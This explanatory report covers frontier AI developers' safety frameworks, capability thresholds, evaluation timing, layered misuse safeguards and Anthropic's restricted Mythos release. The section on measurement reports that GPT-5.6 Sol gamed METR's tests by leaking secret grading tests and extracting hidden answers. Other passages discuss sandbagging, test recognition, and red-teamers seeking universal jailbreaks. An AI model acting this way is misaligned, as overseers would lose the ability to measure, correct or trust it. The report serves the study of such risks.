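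Version 3 also added two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals with target dates, which Anthropic describes as public goals, not hard commitments. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty (a program that pays outsiders for such discoveries). The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on October 6. A dated goal addresses lead time more directly than a threshold does, because the work starts whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. But Anthropic chooses the goals and also judges whether it has met them.

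Anthropic publishes the other document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. It covers all released models and the most significant internal ones, and explains why the company thinks their benefits justify their risks. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether development and deployment continue. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on other companies' models already being dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must also approve.

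### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they mark the points at which a model without extra protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For example, a model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons when it gives people with low or medium resources enough help to increase the expected harm on a severe scale.

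Below each level, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold on its tests to warn that a model might reach the level before the next round of testing. When a model sets off an alert, the company assesses how close it is to the level and draws up a response. This builds a safety margin into the framework, which OpenAI and Anthropic do less explicitly. How well the margin works depends on how far the alert threshold is below the level and how fast models cover that distance.

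Google DeepMind treats security separately from deployment. For each capability level, it recommends a RAND security level for protecting the model's weights: level 2 for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that fully automate it. It presents these as the minimum the whole field should apply. The company prepares a safety case before general release of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level for misuse. For the AI research levels, it also prepares one before large-scale internal use.

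Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) took different approaches in their 2025 frameworks. Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a particular catastrophic plan, so a model's classification depended on what other tools were available. The same model could become less restricted once a competitor released an equivalent.

xAI set numerical limits on behavior. For instance, it required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before deployment. That tests the safeguards, not the underlying ability. It's easy to check and hard to argue with, but it gives no warning that stronger safeguards will soon be needed. A very capable model and a weak one can pass with the same score, and if somebody gets around the filters or steals the weights, the capable one is far more dangerous.

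The three main frameworks compare as follows.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research | CB-1, CB-2, use of AI where it could commit sabotage, or automated research | A test result at the alert threshold for a Critical Capability Level |
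| What must be ready | High: security controls, plus safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Critical: standards not yet written | The company's own plans. The stricter "strong argument" is a recommendation to the industry | A response plan, then a safety case. Security levels are recommendations |
| At which stage | High: security during development, most safeguards before release. Critical: during development | Continuously, with a Risk Report every three to six months | Before general release, and for AI research also before large-scale internal use |
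| Who decides | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and the trust | Internal governance bodies |

In every case the company itself decides. At OpenAI, the leadership also appoints the members of the advisory group and can act without waiting for their advice.

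### Whether thresholds this vague can bind

Critics object that a developer can read such loose definitions however it likes, and the required protections are also loosely defined. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the April 2025 version clearer than the previous one but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Zvi calls version 3 of Anthropic's policy a plan of action, not a set of commitments, because the company asks itself for a strong argument and can change the text at any time.

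Anthropic concedes much of this. When it introduced version 3, it said that models had approached its thresholds but no one could establish whether they had crossed them. TuttoTech reports that the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. Anthropic had hoped that clear thresholds would help build public agreement and joint action among developers, but this uncertainty made that difficult. In version 3.4, it adds that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold or which protections will be enough. It also warns that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment.

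In the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*, Anthropic uses an argument instead of a test to support its view that harm from misaligned models is unlikely. The argument includes the claims that severe, pervasive misalignment it has failed to notice is "very unlikely" in its models, and that if such misalignment did exist, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. An outside expert can examine this reasoning and dispute particular steps, which is harder with a bare statement that a model is below a threshold. But no rule sets how likely Anthropic must be to prevent a catastrophe before it may continue.

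The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to apply, even though it is the closest to being quantitative. In version 3.0, Anthropic described it as compressing two years of AI progress into one. This could mean either doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress in capabilities.

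Clearer wording did not settle whether the models had crossed a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic's August report that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. Anthropic had believed the models were below its early warning threshold, but the evaluators found it plausible that they had already crossed it. The evaluators had read a private version of the report, so secrecy alone does not explain the disagreement.

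Days later, on November 10, Anthropic declared in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it had relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true because the definition covers both expected and observed progress. But some of the policy's duties, such as mandatory outside review of heavily redacted reports, apply only when a *model* crosses the threshold, so it's unclear whether a declaration about the company's future pace triggers them.

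Greater precision also causes problems. Anthropic's first policy named specific placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. When the company replaced them with tasks it considered better, it had to report that it might have broken the letter of its policy. Models are improving so quickly that a fixed test can become useless within months, and a developer may train its models, deliberately or not, to do well on that test.

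Developers have sometimes avoided the problem by comparing new models with old ones. As it became harder to rule out the threshold for automated research, Anthropic promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI required new monitoring for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. Under such a rule, developers still have to compare the two models, but they don't have to establish that the new one could cause a disaster. The rule also takes effect early, which suits safeguards that are useful against many dangers, but developers can't use it to determine when those safeguards stop being enough.

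The objection that the thresholds are vague is strongest when they are treated as promises, because a company that wants to continue can usually find a reading that allows it. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both resolved doubtful cases cautiously. OpenAI did so when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and Anthropic did so when it counted progress that it only expected. So vague thresholds can influence a developer that is willing to apply them strictly. Anthropic's case is weaker evidence, because crossing the threshold added little to what it already had to do. Its policy describes the company's plans at each threshold as a summary of commitments made elsewhere, not as new ones.

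Vague thresholds also make it harder to prepare in time. If the threshold is "many hardened systems", a developer can't tell when its models are an eighth of the way there, because nobody knows how many "many" is. The developer needs a measurable substitute, such as success on a fixed set of simulated attacks, though this may overstate or understate how close the models are to the threshold.

Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. The definitions of the levels could then stay fairly general, as many legal standards do, because a company that profits from a lenient reading would no longer choose how to interpret them.

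## Telling in time that a model is near a threshold

Even if its thresholds are well worded, a developer can act on them in time only if its tests show when a model is getting close. Developers call this testing capability assessment. It combines cheap automated tests, which they can run on every model, with slower, more expensive studies that they save for doubtful cases.

### How a capability assessment runs

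OpenAI starts with automated tests of skills that stand in for the dangerous ability. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests a model may have reached High or Critical capability. In biology, the questions cover five stages of an attack, from having the idea to releasing the biological agent, and include how to diagnose a failed laboratory procedure. OpenAI also tests whether the model can use outside tools directly, for instance to order ingredients online.

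If the results leave doubt, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive". Experts may then try to get dangerous help out of the model, or an outside organization may run longer tests. The most demanding option is a trial in which researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

All of these tests depend on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. A released model refuses many of the questions that matter, so testing it would measure its refusals as much as its ability. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic assumed that attackers might get around its safeguards or steal the weights, so its testers used models without safety training. They also had to fine-tune each model (train it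 further on a small set of examples) to follow instructions and use tools well.

The right amount of elicitation depends on how hard others will try to draw out a model's abilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) notes that outsiders may put far more effort into this than Google does in its testing. Google makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder there than it does. In that area, it may also use its own record of how much AI has sped up its research.

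The last step is to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic was to write a report covering the likeliest routes to harm, the test results, the elicitation, and a forecast of how far scores would rise before the next assessment, and it aimed to finish within about a month. At OpenAI, an advisory group reads a similar report and can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. In both companies, people weigh the scores together with other evidence, so their incentives matter. Williams and Freund relate that Anthropic gave this as one reason for abandoning its old system. Reaching a threshold triggered very costly protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one.

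### Why it is harder to show that a model is below a threshold

A single success, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help, can prove that a model has an ability. Repeated failures don't rule it out, because a better prompt, a new tool or a longer run might have worked. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time assessment as a lower bound on what a model may do once people use it.

Developers have mostly avoided this problem by testing models on easier tasks that any dangerous model could do. A model that fails basic virology questions can't guide a novice through making a virus. Anthropic used the same reasoning for automated research, treating models as below its thresholds as long as they could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

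A test designed to be easier than the threshold takes little effort to run, and failing it is convincing evidence that a model is below the threshold. Passing it doesn't show which side of the threshold the model is on. Researchers call a test saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. By June 2026, METR's lowest estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's leading model was above 11 hours, so tasks of two to eight hours could rule out very little.

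The developer then needs a harder test that is closer to the dangerous activity, which takes longer to build and costs more to run. In biology, the most informative test would be to see whether novices with the model make a working weapon, but nobody can run it. A developer can therefore go a long time without being able to show which side of the threshold a model is on. Anthropic warned in a footnote to version 2.2 that there might be a "substantial period" when it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule it out.

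### Safety margins and the interval between tests

Full assessments take weeks, so developers run them at intervals and need a safety margin to cover the time between them. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic first made a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods triggered a new full assessment.

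A new model has four times the effective compute of an old one if it performs as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have with four times the training compute. Anthropic based the other trigger on elapsed time because it could not measure the capability gained from better prompts and tools.

Unlike the six-month trigger, the compute trigger adapts to the pace of progress. In Anthropic's more recent example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes 12 × log 4 / log 9, or about seven and a half months, so the six-month trigger comes first. If progress is twice as fast, a fourfold increase takes less than four months, and a developer that relied on the calendar alone would test too late. If a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold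 increase until the stronger protections were ready.

Google relies on alert thresholds instead of fixed triggers. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its framework, it promised to run early warning tests often enough to warn it before a model reached a Critical Capability Level. Version 3.1 of the framework sets no interval between tests. Google does a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model, and repeats it for a later version only if the gain in ability could undermine the earlier finding that the risks were acceptable. If progress is too fast for the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

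A numerical example shows how a model can get past such an alert. Suppose that the threshold is the ability to do tasks that take a person 40 hours, that the developer sets its alert at 20 hours, and that it tests every six months. Capability doubles every four months. On January 1, the best model manages tasks of 19 hours, so there is no alert. It reaches 40 hours after

4 × log₂(40/19) ≈ 4.3 months,

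which is in the second week of May. By the next test on July 1, it manages 19 × 2^(6/4) ≈ 54 hours and has been over the threshold for about seven weeks. If the assessment takes another month, the developer learns of the crossing nearly three months late. With a doubling time of seven months, the same model would have reached only 34 hours by July, and the alert would have gone off with the threshold still ahead.

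In general, an alert set at a fraction f of the threshold prevents a missed crossing only if the interval between tests is no longer than D × log₂(1/f), where D is the doubling time. An alert at half the threshold therefore allows an interval of one doubling time, and an alert at a quarter allows two. Time to build safeguards comes on top of the interval, as in the earlier calculation of when to start. For the 40-hour threshold and four-month doubling, the highest safe alerts are:

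| Interval between tests | To avoid a missed crossing | To leave six months for safeguards as well |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14 hours | 5 hours |
| 3 months | 24 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 month | 34 hours | 12 hours |

More frequent testing helps, but developers still need to start work on safeguards early. If safeguards take six months to prepare, even a developer that tests every month must start preparing them when its models are at less than a third of the threshold.

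A developer's response to an alert matters as much as where it sets the alert threshold. Google may respond by changing the threshold if it judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense when the test proves too easy, but a company in a hurry could use up its safety margin the same way. Under the original version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, if a model set off the alert before protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps, to make sure that the model did not reach the critical level unprotected. Those other steps could include using more precise tests, though this depends on such tests being available.

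Evaluators can also create a margin by judging the next few models in advance. METR had found that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated research or from models copying themselves and operating outside human control. When OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could therefore focus on whether it was an incremental step. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, which was on trend, and found no risky change in how OpenAI had built or trained it. This approach saves time only while models improve in small steps.

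### When the measurements break down

The alert formula also assumes that the developer knows its model's time horizon. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 95% confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes, so the upper end was less than five times the lower end. Later models' time horizons have been much harder to estimate, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons above about 16 hours.

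In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model. OpenAI gave it access to a version without guardrails and to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

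| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given; far above the reliable range |

METR has no clearly right way to score attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures may understate the ability of a model that could also have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The result depends so heavily on this choice that Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares it to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

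Errors of this size make it very hard for a developer to decide when to start work on safeguards. At a doubling time of four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 18 months of progress. Even the range from METR's standard method, 5 to 40 hours, spans three doublings, or a year. If the threshold were 40 hours, the developer could not tell whether its model had already reached it or was still a year away.

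METR considered none of the three values robust. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities, that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in that area. That is a reasonable judgment about one model, but the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, which is when a developer most needs a measurement. METR's review is also a limited outside check. OpenAI had the right to approve the published text, and although METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

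METR could reduce some of these problems with better tasks. It believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, and longer tasks would let it measure more capable models. But if a task takes a skilled person several weeks, METR also needs weeks to time people on it, and models may double in ability once or twice while METR builds a new set.

### Models that recognize tests

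Cheating raises a model's score, but a model that recognizes a test could also lower its score on purpose if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions or further training. Researchers call this sandbagging. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, reported that one model's rate of recognizing tests rose from 2% to 20.6% in a training run. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment.

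A model can recognize a test without sandbagging. METR did not report that Sol held back, and Sol's cheating suggests it was trying to score well. Recognition makes a test of ability less reliable only if the model also has some reason to do badly. Tests of behavior are more vulnerable, because a model may act more carefully when it knows someone is checking. This matters for thresholds that depend partly on what a model tends to do, such as Anthropic's threshold for sabotage. Google now treats stealth and situational awareness as a separate capability level.

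OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging with elicitation that overcomes it or, if that fails, by assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. Either response requires testers to notice the sandbagging first. They can currently often do this by reading the chain of thought, and METR praises OpenAI for not training models on that text, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions. METR found the visible misbehavior in Sol somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model showed much less misbehavior, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. An outside tester who examines only the finished model can't tell whether it behaves well or hides its misbehavior, so METR says that finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

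### From written tests to the laboratory

In biology, the difficulty is more that a high score may not mean danger than that tests mismeasure a model's ability. According to a METR post on biology trials (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts in early 2025 at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it remained unclear whether a novice with such a model could do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

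Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure was whether they could complete three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that served as a stand-in for a dangerous one.

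Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further in 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

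Computer-based tests of models from the same period gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. AISI likewise found a nearly fivefold gain when non-experts wrote laboratory protocols. These ratios measure different things, so the exact difference between 4.16 and 1.4 isn't meaningful, but novices clearly gain more on computer-based tasks than in hands-on laboratory work.

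Several observations help explain this. The models often gave participants wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and a novice may not know enough to spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video conveys manual skills better than text. Many people also didn't make full use of the models. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

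A developer that uses written tests to judge whether a model has reached a biological threshold will therefore probably conclude that it has before the model can help novices much in practice. That errs on the side of safety, and the trial is a poor reason to raise the threshold. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It therefore can't reliably distinguish a useless assistant from one that doubles a novice's odds. The researchers also caution against treating the result as a worst case, since users are becoming more skilled and newer tools make fewer errors. The trial tested only novices, whereas Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns teams with doctorates, who are much better able to recognize a wrong answer.

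Even so, developers can use trials like this to judge how much help should count as dangerous, because the results have a link to risk that written test scores lack. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain. Their estimates moved closer together after they saw the actual results and each other's forecasts.

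Trials are too slow to run on every model, however. Nearly eight months passed between the start of this one and the publication of its results, enough time for almost two doublings at the four-month rate. Trials are more useful for calibrating quick tests. A developer could run one every year or so, learn how scores on written tests translate into laboratory success, and adjust the score that triggers an alert.

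### Treating a model as dangerous when tests can't tell

When tests can't settle whether a model is past a threshold, the developer still has to decide which protections to apply. Under precautionary classification, it treats the model as past the threshold because it can't show otherwise. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. OpenAI followed the same principle in August 2026, when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

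The argument for this rule is that leaving a dangerous model unprotected can do far more harm than protecting a safe one unnecessarily. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is over the threshold. Adding the protections is worthwhile if, for a model that is over the threshold, the harm they would be expected to prevent is more than 20 times their cost. That is easy to believe for a pandemic or a widespread cyberattack. The rule also removes any advantage in testing badly, because a weak or inconclusive test leads to stronger protections.

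In biology, for example, Zhang and colleagues note that a notable gain among novices in Anthropic's own trials contributed to the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. The laboratory trial, which also included Opus 4, found no significant benefit for novices on its main measure. If Anthropic had waited for that evidence, the model would have had weaker protections until February 2026 at the earliest, and Anthropic would still not have had a clear answer on whether the stricter ones were needed.

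Customers are the first to lose out from precaution. Anthropic listed interim measures for a model without its full protections, including blocking answers and switching users to a weaker model in the dangerous subject. A vaccine researcher may then lose the same help as an attacker, and if the model was below the threshold all along, the restriction did not improve safety.

The label also becomes less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High in both cybersecurity and biology, from the flagship Sol to Luna, the cheapest. Even if all three deserve it, outsiders can no longer tell from the classification which model is most dangerous, and OpenAI has to fit the safeguards to each model's abilities separately. Using the same label for "demonstrated" and "not ruled out" also makes it harder for governments and other companies to judge how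 alarmed they should be. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing the strength of its evidence with each classification and stating in advance what evidence would lead it to lower one. Google's version 3.1 instead adds Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that appear below its critical levels, so that protections can rise in smaller steps.

Classifying a model at a higher level as a precaution is most disruptive at the top level. When Anthropic did this, it also had to show that the model did not need the next level of protection. The same uncertainty can arise at that next level, where the company has not yet designed the protections. A mistaken classification at OpenAI's High level wastes some money and leads to some refused requests, but at Critical the company's 2025 rules require it to halt development. A company facing a halt has a strong motive to decide that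 its tests have ruled the threshold out. Precautionary classification is therefore easiest to sustain when the safeguards for the next level already exist.

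## Safeguards against misuse and restricted release

A developer that classifies a model as dangerous must keep people from misusing it. No single safeguard is reliable enough, so developers layer several. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter what users send and receive, check who the users are, search stored conversations for abuse, and fix weaknesses as they discover or learn of them. If these layers aren't strong enough for a general release, the developer can still offer the model to a small group of vetted users.

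### The layers and how early developers can build them

Refusal training is the part of post-training in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests. It adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but a model that learns to refuse too readily also turns away legitimate users. Developers can write the rules and collect example requests well before a launch, but they can't do the training until the new model exists, so this layer always comes late. It is also fragile. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that anyone with a model's weights can often undo refusal training easily, and that refusals barely hindered the institute's tests of recent open-weight models.

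Classifiers are separate programs that read the exchange between user and model and block it if it looks dangerous. They use computing power on every request, and they block some harmless work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced both problems. The classifiers judge each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because judging answers alone had left gaps. A first classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second, which uses more computing power. If the first check uses a hundredth as much computing power as the second and passes on 1% of exchanges, the average exchange uses 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 2% of the computing power of the second check. The system also uses linear probes, which are simple calculations on the internal activity the model already produces. The paper reports a 40-fold reduction in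 computing power compared with its baseline classifier.

A developer can build text classifiers months before a new model is ready, because they need only examples of dangerous and harmless exchanges and can be tested on a weaker model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a plan of this kind, in which the company would first launch new cybersecurity safeguards with a less dangerous Opus model and refine them there. Linear probes can't be prepared as early, because they use a model's internal activity, which differs between models, so the developer has to refit them for each one.

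Account checks don't depend on the model, so a developer can set them up years in advance. Their main drawbacks are delay and lost privacy. For example, Anthropic asks individuals for a government-issued photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, before giving them fewer cyber restrictions.

These checks make the filters more effective by limiting how often an attacker can try. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 gets past the filters. Someone who can make 1,000 attempts succeeds with a probability of

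1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If the developer closes the account after 20 attempts, the probability falls to about 2%, provided the attacker can't open another account. The calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who finds a method that works every time and therefore needs only one account.

Later detection means searching stored conversations for abuse that the filters missed. It comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but it can interrupt a project that needs hundreds of them. A developer can build the monitoring software early, but examples of real abuse become available only after people start using the model. Customers also give up some confidentiality. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default and is preparing a system that would run the monitoring on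 records stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

Rapid repair relies on people who report weaknesses, such as bug bounty participants, and on engineers who can update the classifiers. A developer can hire the engineers and rehearse the procedure before launch, but it can't repair a weakness that nobody has found.

Apart from refusal training, these layers work only while the developer controls access to the model, so they offer no protection once the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

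### How a developer decides that the layers suffice

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to judge whether its protections against misuse were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". That wording doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate or a number of attempts. In practice, the developer hires people to attack the system and uses their results to decide whether the protections are strong enough.

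One example of such evidence is the test of the new classifiers, in which testers spent over 1,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question. No attack met the standard for full success, which required getting answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

That is strong evidence against an easy, general way around the safeguards. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could get nothing useful, because an attack that produced several detailed answers would still have fallen short of the standard. A popular product also attracts far more effort than the test did. If 10,000 people each spent an hour attacking a newly released model, they would put in almost six times as many hours as the testers. A developer therefore needs to monitor for attacks and fix weaknesses quickly even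 after a good test result.

Perez and Sharma also measured how much the classifiers interfere with ordinary use. The classifiers refused 0.05% of production traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. This average is low partly because few customers ask about subjects close to dangerous ones. If one exchange in 1,000 came from biologists whose questions resemble an attacker's, the system could refuse half of those and still refuse only 0.05% of all traffic. Anthropic would have to measure refusals among biologists separately to know how much the safeguards hinder science.

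Outside testers can check a developer's judgment. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the AI Security Institute (AISI) as working with developers to test leading systems and fix weaknesses before wide use. This testing depends on the developer's cooperation, and AISI doesn't decide whether the developer may launch.

Safeguards for cybersecurity are harder to get right than those for biology. Few people need detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, so a filter can block most of that subject without hindering many legitimate users. In cybersecurity, an attacker and a defender may ask the same question about the same piece of code. A filter based only on the conversation often can't distinguish them, so the developer needs to know who is asking.

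### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had considered this problem before it had a model that raised it. Its May 2025 policy mentioned "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models with advanced cyber abilities. Anthropic also suggested that such models might not need stricter standards, because defenders could use the same abilities. But it saw no clear reason to expect that defenses against biological weapons would improve enough to compensate.

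On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

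Mythos Preview found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers of both programs fixed the flaws before the announcement.

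The May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

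Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The results dwindled at each step:

| Step | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some the firms had not checked | 530 |
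| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic says the number of patches is small because most reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work already had too much to do. Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* gives a total of 97 patches, perhaps because it also counts less serious flaws.

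In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier finds it strange that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, objects that Anthropic withholds the details, and denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. The security company VulnCheck adds that Claude itself made the first severity ratings.

The outside reviews address part of this criticism. Reviewers found that 90.6% of the flaws they checked were real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model overstated the severity of many. The jump that AISI measured supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, also beat AISI's trend, which suggests that Anthropic's lead was brief. Keeping unpatched flaws secret is standard practice and protects users, but it means that outsiders cannot verify much of the partners'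 total.

### Widening access

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. But Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools, and the roughly 200 members were at most 0.2% of that number.

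The company said that it couldn't yet release such a model to everyone, because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards that were both strong and precise enough. It later compromised by selling one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to the general public with safeguards that block or limit dangerous work, while Claude Mythos 5.2 goes to vetted users. Fable scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%, so the safeguards hindered ordinary scientific users little, at least on this test.

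On October 6, Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted cyber access with three tiers and moved Glasswing's members to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets these terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorized test attacks and exploit development | Authorized test attacks on systems such as power grids |
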